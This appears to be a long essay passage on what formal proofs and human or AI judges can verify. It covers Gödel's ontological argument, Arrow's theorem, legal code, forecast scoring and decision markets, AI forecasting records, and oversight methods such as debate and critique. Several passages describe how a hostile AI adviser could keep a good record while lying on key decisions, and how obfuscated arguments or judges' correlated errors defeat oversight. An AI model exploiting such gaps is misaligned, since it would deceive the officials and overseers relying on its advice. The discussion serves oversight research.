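Gödel's own manuscript defines an essence without requiring that the thing actually have the property. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property implies every property and, by Gödel's definition, is an essence of everything. For anything to exist necessarily, something would have to be different from itself, so nothing can exist necessarily. But Gödel's axioms make necessary existence a positive property, and by step 1 every positive property could belong to something.

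Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed this contradiction until 2013, when the automated prover Leo-II found it. They then needed a long time to understand the prover's output. The philosopher Robert Adams had come close, since he saw that a property nothing could have would be an essence of everything, but he did not call the axioms inconsistent.

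The mathematician Timothy Chow called the problem "a minor, fixable bug" in a 2022 message that Benzmüller answered in *Odifreddi*, a mailing-list thread. It is easy to fix. Scott had added the missing requirement to his version because it seemed natural to him, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction, and the requirement also appears in some of Gödel's earlier notes. But any statement follows from contradictory axioms, so the axioms in Gödel's manuscript can be used to prove both that God exists and that he does not. A gatekeeper that checked only whether each step followed from these axioms would have released any conclusion.

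The model finder confirmed that Scott's axioms are consistent by finding a situation in which all of them are true. The situation is one world containing one being, which is God-like. This rules out a contradiction among the axioms but gives no reason to think they are true of our world.

Formalization also showed how much Gödel's argument depends on a footnote. Gödel used an axiom that if two properties are positive, so is having both, rather than assuming that being God-like is positive. A footnote extended the axiom to any number of properties. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, proves that the axiom is too weak without the footnote. In his counterexample, only the natural numbers exist, and for each number, being greater than it is a positive property. A number can have any two of these properties, but no number has all of them, so nothing is God-like.

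### Whatever is true is necessarily true

Scott's axioms imply that nothing could have been otherwise, a consequence that many philosophers dislike and some people read as an argument against free will. Suppose it is raining in Princeton. A God-like being then has the odd property of being such that it is raining in Princeton. Being God-like necessarily implies every property that such a being has, and there is a God-like being in every accessible world, so it is raining in Princeton in all of them. The same reasoning works for any other truth.

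The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out this result, called modal collapse, long before anyone formalized the argument. Provers have since confirmed it. For *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), Benzmüller used Claude to translate the formal proofs into Lean, whose kernel checked them. He then used Lean to list the axioms each result depends on.

| Result in Scott's version | Axioms used | Two-way accessibility |
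|---|---|---|
| There is at most one God-like being | Opposites | Not used |
| Every positive property could belong to something | Opposites, Inheritance | Not used |
| Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being | Opposites, Permanence | Not used |
| There is necessarily a God-like being | All five | Used |
| Whatever is true is necessarily true | All five | Used |

The list shows what one proof used, and another proof might need less. The collapse is still hard to avoid, because the results in the last two rows use the same premises. A believer cannot escape it by giving up an axiom that the proof of God's existence never needed.

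Benzmüller and Scott think Gödel probably wanted the collapse. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Gomes argued that it is built into any theory in which positive properties have a certain structure with God at the top. Benzmüller replies in *Demodalising Gödel's God?* by describing two worlds that contain the same single being. A property is positive in a world if the being has it there. Both worlds have the required structure, and the being is God-like in both, but it can rain in one and not in the other. The property of being such that it is raining is then positive only in the rainy world, which violates Permanence.

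He also proves that, given this structure, Permanence is equivalent to the collapse. The remaining dispute is whether Permanence should count as part of the structure. Srećko Kovač instead avoids the collapse by keeping the axioms but denying that "being such that it is raining" is a property.

Checking the proof also doesn't depend on what "positive" means. Benzmüller and Scott report that the same reasoning, with the axioms rewritten for negative properties, proves that a being with every negative property necessarily exists. The proof is about God only if goodness obeys the axioms. They require exactly one of "being left-handed" and "not being left-handed" to be a positive property, which a reader may doubt.

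Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say that judging the axioms "remains a human responsibility". The formal work can still influence that judgment. Someone who is sure that it might not have rained today now has a reason to reject at least one of the premises, though not any particular one.

Researchers have used provers to make similar discoveries elsewhere in philosophy. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) mentions an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a published paper had left as an exercise. It also mentions a version of St Anselm's argument for God's existence in which a prover showed that one of the three premises was enough to reach the conclusion. This makes the argument shorter but not necessarily more convincing, because the conclusion now depends entirely on that premise.

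### Arrow's theorem and what it means for voting

In economics, a formal proof can be beyond serious doubt while people still argue about its practical meaning. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more options into a single ranking for society. He showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent ranking, whatever the voters' own rankings are.
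- If every voter prefers A to B, society does too.
- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Arrow's original proofs of his impossibility theorem contained minor mistakes. *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023) recounts that Julian Blau found them and that Arrow then adjusted his conditions. Tobias Nipkow and Freek Wiedijk later formalized the theorem in the proof assistants Isabelle and Mizar, respectively. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that Nipkow found no errors in one published proof, although one statement in it took 20 more lines to justify. He found two omissions in another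 proof that prevented him from formalizing it as written.

The theorem also assumes a finite number of voters. Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many voters, a rule can meet the conditions without a dictator, but *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) notes that this exception disappears if a computer must be able to carry out the rule. Real elections have finitely many voters, so their designers have to give up one of the conditions.

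The third premise is the one people usually consider rejecting. Suppose five people each give 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three rank the options A-B-C and two rank them B-A-C, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If those two move A below C, A drops to 6 points and B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

One reader may think this is a serious flaw, because the two voters could have lied about C to beat A. Another may think the result should depend on where they rank C, because putting C between B and A can show how strongly they prefer B. A proof assistant would confirm the scores and the theorem, but the two readers would still disagree about which voting rule to adopt.

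### Asking Claude for proofs in moral philosophy

Moral philosophers also prove impossibility theorems. They take several principles that most people find attractive and show that no theory can satisfy all of them. The proofs are often short, and the hard part is finding principles whose conflict teaches something. In an informal test, one writer asked Claude in three separate sessions to produce new theorems of this kind.

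The first result was that moral uncertainty does not offer a way around a known impossibility theorem about the value of different populations. The writer found this somewhat interesting but obvious. The second concerned theories that care about both total welfare and the worst complaint any individual could make. He found it uninteresting because it followed entirely from the definition of a complaint, and the part about welfare was irrelevant. The third was that no AI agent could meet five reasonable conditions, but this was a trivial special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Claude noticed the weaknesses of the second and third results without being asked.

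The writer had checked the proofs only quickly. A philosopher who read them more closely noticed that one proof introduced an axiom and never used it, and that another had "e.g." in the formal statement of an axiom. Formalization would have exposed both faults, since Lean lists the axioms a proof uses and would reject an axiom containing "e.g." But Lean would have accepted a tidied-up version of the theorem about complaints. Three proofs and one judge are weak evidence of what AI systems can do in moral philosophy, especially as a better set-up might have produced better theorems.

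### Turning law into code

A law affects people even when its wording is unclear, so somebody has to decide what it means. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for turning legislation, such as tax law, into code. Its designers keep the code close to the legal text so that it can be followed by lawyers, who are better placed than programmers to judge whether it matches the law.

Translating a rule into formal language can reveal an ambiguity in its wording. Suppose a law says, "A household shall receive £1,000 a year for each child, reduced by 5 percent of its income above £30,000." A household with three children and an income of £40,000 is £10,000 above the threshold, 5 percent of which is £500. The household receives £2,500 if the reduction applies once to the whole payment, but £1,500 if it applies to the amount for each child.

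People could read the sentence for years without noticing that it has two meanings, but a program has to calculate one figure or the other. A proof assistant could confirm that a program for either meaning follows its formula. To decide which formula is the law, a lawyer might look at the legislature's purpose. If that did not help, a court or the legislature would have to choose.

Writing the program doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the ambiguity. A programmer who thinks of only one meaning will code that one, and the proof will still be valid. A lawyer who compares the code with the text is more likely to notice the other meaning.

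Once somebody has spotted the ambiguity, a computer can show how much depends on which reading is chosen. It could prove that the two readings give the same payment to every household with only one child, and to every household with an income of £30,000 or less. It could also search for households that are owed different amounts under two sections of the law, just as Leo-II found a contradiction in Gödel's axioms.

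Other questions are harder to turn into formulas. If a child spends half of each week with each parent, the law may not make clear which household the child belongs to. A programmer can avoid the question by having the applicant enter the number of children in the household, but then the applicant has to interpret the law.

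## Policy and strategic advice, and how far forecasts can be scored

A government that asks for strategic advice wants to compare what would happen under each of its options. The advice rests on forecasts that nobody can check when the government has to decide. Later events show how good some of these forecasts were, and there are reliable ways to score them. But the scores usually don't cover the comparison between options.

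### The parts of a piece of advice

Suppose a government wants a rival country to agree to limit the size of the AI systems it trains. An adviser recommends selling the rival advanced chips in return for inspections (option A) rather than restricting chip sales first and negotiating afterwards (option B). The table divides this advice into parts, using invented details.

| Part | What the adviser claims | What could test it |
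|---|---|---|
| Picture of the situation | The rival is training two systems above the proposed limit | Intelligence reports now, or the rival's own records years later |
| Options | A and B are the only serious ones | Somebody may think of a better one, but no test shows that none exists |
| Forecasts | The chance that the rival signs within two years is 70 percent under A and 40 percent under B | Events over the next two years, but only for the option the government chooses |
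| Responses by others | If the government chooses A, an ally will start selling chips to the rival too | The ally's behaviour, if the government chooses A |
| Weighing of outcomes | An agreement is worth 100 units, while A costs 20 and B costs 5 whether or not the rival signs | No event |

With these figures, A has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, and B has 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35. If the other figures are right, A is better whenever B's chance of success is below 55 percent. As with the two research projects compared earlier, a machine could confirm that threshold but not whether B's true chance is below it.

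### Scoring a probability

The most common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

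The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score if they report what they believe. Suppose an adviser believes that the chance of success is q but reports p. The score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her report has no effect on the last term, and (p − q)² is zero only if she reports q. If she believes 70 percent, she expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.25 for claiming 90 percent. Squaring the difference is essential, because if the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.42 for an honest 70 percent and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

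A single score is weak evidence of skill. If A succeeds, the adviser who said 70 percent scores 0.09, while a reckless one who said 100 percent gets a better score of 0. When each decision has a true 70 percent chance of success, an adviser who always says 70 percent needs about 84 forecasts before their expected lead over one who always says 90 percent is twice its standard error.

### The option that nobody tries

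Suppose the government chooses A and the rival signs. The forecast for A scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Nobody can score the forecast for B, because nobody finds out what would have happened under B. If the adviser believed that B had a 60 percent chance, its expected value was 55 and the government should have chosen it. By saying 40 percent, she led the government to the worse option without hurting her score.

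An adviser with shares in a chip company would have an obvious reason to do this, but one who cares only about her score can have a reason too. Suppose the government always picks the option with the highest stated chance of success, and she thinks a third option, C, has a 5 percent chance. If she is honest about all three, the government picks A and she expects a score of 0.21. If she is honest about C but claims that A and B have a 1 percent chance each, the government picks C and she expects a better score of about 0.05. Only her forecast for C is then scored, and because that forecast was honest, her record looks excellent.

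Competition between advisers does not solve this. The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts take turns revising a public estimate of each option's outcome. The decision-maker reads the final estimates, picks an option, and pays each expert according to how much he or she improved the estimate for that option. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who has to hire one of two software developers, here called Ann and Ben. The current estimates are a 60 percent chance that Ann would finish a project on time and an 80 percent chance that Ben would. An expert thinks Ben's figure is right but Ann's should be 70 percent. If he says so, the manager hires Ben and the expert earns nothing, since he improved only the estimate for Ann. He can expect to earn money if he also claims that Ben's chance is below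 70 percent, so that the manager hires Ann.

### Choosing by lot

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a way to get a single expert to reveal which option is best. But they proved that if a market has several experts and the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy for all of them.

Chen and colleagues extended this result by proving that a decision market can strictly reward honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts say. To see why, suppose the government is certain not to choose option B, and two advisers disagree only about B. Any report then has the same expected score for both of them, so no scoring rule can give each a better expected score for reporting her own belief than for reporting the other's.

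If the government is willing to draw lots, it can restore honesty by dividing each score by the probability of the option it drew. Suppose it chooses A with a probability of 90 percent and B with a probability of 10 percent. The adviser's score for A then counts about 1.1 times if the draw picks A, and her score for B counts 10 times if it picks B. On average she gets

0.9 × (score for A ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (score for B ÷ 0.1) = score for A + score for B.

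This is what she would get if the government could try both options. Now, saying 40 percent when she believes 60 percent adds 0.04 to her expected score, and she gains nothing by influencing the odds of the draw.

With the lottery, the government loses 10 percent of the difference between the two options, or 1.5 units on average. It could reduce that loss by making B less likely, but the payments would grow. If a good forecast normally earns up to £1,000, the government might owe £10,000 when B has a one-in-ten chance and £1 million when B has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Chen and colleagues show that this trade-off is unavoidable.

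Governments will rarely accept such a lottery for grave decisions. A minister would have to tell the public that a random number had led her to pick the plan her advisers thought worse. She would be strongly tempted to ignore the draw, and if her advisers expected that, they would have no reason to be honest about B. Chen and colleagues say that even a manager who might hire the slower developer at random is "simply not credible". Grave decisions may include options such as going to war, or leaving an AI system running when it may be out of control. A government can exclude such options from the draw, but then the lottery gives nobody a reason to forecast their effects honestly. Drawing lots makes more sense for small, frequent decisions, such as which towns should get a job-training scheme first.

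Researchers have found ways to avoid the lottery in some cases. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), advisers report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. The decision-maker can then pick the best-looking option, because each adviser is unsure which option that will be and has to make every forecast carefully. This only works if advisers are uncertain about one another's reports. It might fail with several copies of one AI model, since each copy could guess what the others would say.

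*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something people can observe for every option. Before hiring anyone, the manager could give both developers a short test and ask the experts to predict the results. A government could have its diplomats sound out the rival about both A and B, and score the adviser on how well she predicted the replies. But someone would still have to judge how well a friendly reply predicts that the rival will sign.

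Chen and colleagues also assume that experts care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with advisers who have a stake in the decision. A decision-maker can more easily allow for a stake they know about, such as shares in a chip company. A hostile AI system may have goals that nobody knows, and it may care about them far more than about its score.

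### Human and AI records

Scores are much more useful for forecasts that do not depend on what a government decides. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that well-known pundits predicted world events no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", in the words of the Long Now Foundation, and often did worse than ordinary people who followed the news. He later helped run a team in a forecasting tournament organized by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. He called the team members who consistently did much better than the rest superforecasters.

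According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters in Tetlock's project were more intelligent, more open-minded and more knowledgeable about politics than the others. They also spent longer on their forecasts, revised them more often, and benefited from working in teams and from training in probability. The British government has since set up Cosmic Bazaar, an internal tournament in which civil servants, diplomats and intelligence staff forecast anonymously (Arc Digital, *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*).

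AI systems have recently caught up with very good human forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly compared a team of the leading AI systems with a team of professional human forecasters. A score of 0 in the table means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the AI team did worse. The first four rows come from *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) and the last from Metaculus.

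| Period | AI team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The latest comparison used 99 questions, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the AI team's wins were often by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system.

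In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. It acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares AI systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. The company has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair.

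Some of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's current price before they answer. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore do well on these questions by staying close to what other people already thought.

The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI systems, is stronger evidence. In the spring of 2026 the best AI system came third. On 5 September an AI system won for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours. The questions included the price of oil and whether an outbreak of hantavirus would spread beyond a ship's passengers. The best human forecasters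 do not necessarily enter, and in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such contests to exhibition matches. Together, the results suggest that the best AI systems are about as good as the best people at predicting events a few months away.

AI forecasts are also far cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from a group of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A government could ask about hundreds of possible developments instead of one or two. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British competitor, has already worked for the British government.

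A good forecasting record is less reassuring if the forecaster may be hostile. An AI system could make a thousand honest forecasts about oil prices and outbreaks, which people can score within months, and lie about the one decision it cares about. The record would show that the system can forecast well, but not that it would forecast honestly when it could gain by lying.

### Years ahead

Strategic decisions often depend on events that are years away, and forecasts are less accurate for more distant events. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen, about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance. The Metaculus Cup covers only events up to four months ahead.

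Old forecasts might show how well people can predict the distant future, but most are impossible to score. *How feasible is long range forecasting* summarizes a study by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and few gave a probability. The information needed to check even a precise forecast may be missing. Open Philanthropy notes that a government agency may have stopped measuring the quantity.

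A better source is a set of probabilities that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. This shows that expertise can help over decades on some subjects. But the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and the results concern people, not AI systems.

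AI systems readily produce long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and getting an answer of 7 percent after five minutes. Nobody can score this forecast before 2040, and perhaps not even then, because the United States, as the system's explanation noted, does not routinely count colds.

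Researchers could avoid the wait by testing an AI system on the past. A system with no information from after 2006 could make forecasts for 2026, and people could score them at once. Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult. Telling a model to ignore that information is not enough, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which this left a 52 percent gap in Brier scores. Researchers would need to train a capable model only on old documents, and even then would have to check that those documents contained nothing recent.

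Forecasts of rare events are also hard to score. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5 percent a year and another at 1 percent, and the first is right. There is still a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 years will pass without a catastrophe, and the second adviser will then have the better Brier score. If the catastrophe would end civilization, nobody could score the forecasts after it happened.

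Advice about AI draws on forecasts with a particularly poor record. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. A single surprise proves little, since an event with a 5 percent chance happens one time in twenty, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a shared mistake. Forecasters may rely on how often similar things happened in the past, which works well in most fields but badly in one that is speeding up.

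Accuracy on short-range forecasts may not show whom to believe about the longer term either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By the middle of 2025, 38 of the near-term questions had answers. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. That tie does not help a government decide which group to trust about the rest of the century.

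### Forecasting the effect of a choice

A government most needs conditional forecasts, such as the chance that the rival signs if the government sells it chips. Companies already offer these. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a system that forecasts both cases together, with and without the condition, so that the two answers are coherent.

A machine can check some kinds of coherence. If the adviser gives a 70 percent chance of an agreement under A and a 40 percent chance under B, and thinks the government is equally likely to choose either, then to be consistent she must put the overall chance at 55 percent. But 90 percent and 20 percent would also give 55 percent overall, so coherence cannot show whether the forecasts are accurate.

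In about 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten's author thought that AI systems had improved since then but were still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters.

An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead. Suppose the government will offer chips only if secret talks are already going well. The rival is then likely to sign whenever the government makes the offer, so 70 percent may be an accurate forecast even if the chips make no difference. But the government wants to know what effect the offer would have, given how the talks stand now. Drawing lots would also solve this problem, because a random draw doesn't depend on the talks.

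The institute is using a strategy game, Freeciv, to test how well AI systems can predict what a decision will cause. A researcher can save a game, change one decision and play on many times to see what actually happens under both options. A system that fails this test probably should not advise a government. Success would show that a system can tell a cause from a sign, but in a game whose rules are known, unlike those of a rival government.

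### Advice that changes what it predicts

Advice, unlike a weather forecast, is meant to change what people do, so it can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an adviser warns that there is an 80 percent chance that spies will steal a company's most advanced AI model within a year. The company improves its security and nobody steals the model. The warning gets a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent, although it may have prevented the theft. The adviser could protect her record by saying "80 percent if the company does nothing", but nobody can score that forecast once the company has improved its security.

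Other people may also react to the advice. If the rival learns that the government expects it to accept the offer, it may hold out for more chips. A forecast can also come true because people believe it, as when a prediction that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. An adviser rewarded for accuracy therefore has a reason to make self-fulfilling predictions. Proper scoring rules do not prevent this, because they reward a match between forecast and outcome regardless of what caused it.

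### Weighing the outcomes

Even with perfect forecasts, the government would still have to judge how much each outcome is worth. The adviser assumed that an agreement was worth 100 units. If a minister thinks it is worth only 40, because she expects the limits to be out of date in a few years, A has an expected value of 8 and B has 11, so she should choose B. The two options tie when an agreement is worth 50. Her reason is partly a forecast, which people could eventually check. But two ministers who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about how much to give up now for a lower risk of catastrophe later.

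An adviser can influence this weighing without arguing for it, by choosing which outcomes to forecast. A persuasive AI system might do so very effectively. If the adviser gives the chance that the rival signs an agreement but leaves out the chance that it signs and then cheats, the minister may overvalue the agreement, and the forecast can still get an excellent score.

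## Judging research without a proof

If nobody can write a specification for good research advice, someone has to judge the advice. AI safety researchers have proposed four ways to help people, or weaker AI systems, judge the work of more capable AI systems. The table shows how a funder could use each one to judge an AI system's recommendation to pay for a new method of detecting lies told by AI systems.

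| Check | What happens | What the judge must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the question into parts | People answer many small questions about the project and combine the answers | Get nearly all the small questions right |
| Critique | A second AI system looks for flaws in the recommendation | Tell real flaws from invented ones |
| Rubric | Someone awards points for each item on a written list | Recognize whether the project really meets each item |
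| Debate | Two AI systems argue for and against the project | Settle the last disputed point correctly, however well each side argues |

A proof assistant needs none of these abilities. Unless it has a bug, it rejects a false step no matter how well an AI system argues for that step. A judge can make mistakes, and an AI system may learn which ones a particular judge tends to make.

### Breaking a question into parts

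This approach is also known as factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a person dividing a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. The funder might ask whether anyone has already tried the method, whether the team can finish within its budget, and whether AI companies would use the result. Anyone who finds one of these questions too hard divides it again. Once the questions are small enough, people answer them and combine the answers to settle the original question.

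AI systems could do most of this work. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the researcher Beth Barnes described how developers would first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person would then use that model to tackle larger tasks, and developers would train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. Each repetition would add another layer of dividing tasks into smaller ones.

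Small errors add up here as they do over the steps of a long plan. If a judge answers 30 questions and has an independent 98 percent chance of getting each one right, the judge will get them all right only about 55 percent of the time. The list of questions may also be incomplete. If nobody asks whether an AI system could learn to evade the lie detector, the funder could answer all the other questions correctly and still waste the money.

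### Asking a second model for flaws

A critic can save the funder from searching the whole recommendation for flaws. If the critic objects that another team tried the same method and failed, the funder can check the objection by reading that team's paper.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles. One AI system proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed, and a weaker system judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer unopposed. With a critic, judges did significantly better in three of five pairings of models, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit.

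In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less of the work after hearing from a critic, and tended to repeat its opinion. Both problems could affect a funder. A critic with no special insight into which research will succeed adds little, and a funder who defers to it is just trusting one AI system instead of another. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to work that a program cannot check.

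### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria with points attached, and it is closer to a formal specification than the other checks are. An expert might write a rubric that gives a research plan three points for naming a result that would prove its idea wrong and two for a realistic budget. A person or an AI system then grades the plan on each item, and a program adds up the points.

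The program will add the points correctly, but the criteria are written in ordinary language, so a team could earn the three points by naming a result that nobody expects to see. Graders may also apply the same criteria differently. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), AI judges looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. Gemini and Claude flagged about 26 percent of the same 300 solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent. Checking each step for errors was a poor way to find shortcuts, because a solver can make no mistakes and still skip the analysis the problem was meant to test, for example by finding a number through repeatedly halving the range it might lie in. The judges also tended to miss shortcuts in problems too hard for them to solve.

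A panel of AI judges is of limited help because its members tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between the errors of judges running on the same MiniMax model, and of about 0.95 for a smaller model. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, by the usual formula for correlated votes. Mixing models from different companies did not make the errors independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel was significantly more accurate than its best single member. The median verdict of three language models was wrong in 82 of the 83 cases where one system was confidently wrong.

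### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems receive a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

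Irving and colleagues give the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects to Bali because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the point on which the debate ends, instead of comparing everything about the two places. This works if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which they call their central claim.

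They support the idea with a theorem about which questions a judge with limited computing time can decide. On her own, she can decide only what she can work out quickly. With one adviser, she can also accept answers that are hard to find but quick to check. With two perfect debaters, she can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation took longer than the age of the universe.

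Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She has to say how many of them are below 500,000 and how many are above. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, and Bob points out a wrong one. Alice then splits that range in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the figures add up and test whether that number is prime. For a range up to a billion billion, the debate would take about 60 rounds.

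Bob can always point to the wrong half because he knows the correct count for every range. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final question. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

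Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A standard test proves that the number has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims is false, but an honest opponent could not say which without a calculation far beyond ordinary computers. They doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, but they could build similar arguments for every physics problem they were studying, and these looked much like honest ones.

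They conclude that judges can trust a long argument only if a search would be likely to find any flaw in it, or if it would survive several flaws. They believe that the arguments for many important decisions meet neither condition. An expert can also have good reason to be 90 percent confident of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This is a serious problem for research judgment, because a scientist who senses that a project will fail may be drawing on experience of hundreds of earlier ones, and a debate would require her to turn that experience into explicit claims.

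### Protocols that limit the honest side's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computing power than solving the problem takes. The number of human judgments stays the same however large the problem is. To check a contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. Lean's kernel has accepted a formal proof of one of the main theorems, a result that allows for some randomness in human judgments.

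The drawback is that the honest side has to write out its whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own reasoning was short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to avoid this cost by giving the debaters different jobs:

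1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two claims a probability of 50 percent. Alice does not know where the factors are either, so she can only guess which figure is too low. Bob therefore wins on average and no longer has to find the flaw.

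An honest Alice may now lose as well. Suppose her argument depends on 100 independent steps, and Bob gives each a 99 percent chance of being true. Her conclusion then has only a 37 percent chance of being true, and she may be unable to show that 99 percent is too low for any particular step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for honest arguments only if small changes in the probabilities barely affect the conclusion. A claim backed by many overlapping experiments might qualify, but a long chain of reasoning about how AI companies will behave in ten years probably would not. An earlier version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three co-authors found and fixed the error.

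### Experiments with weaker judges

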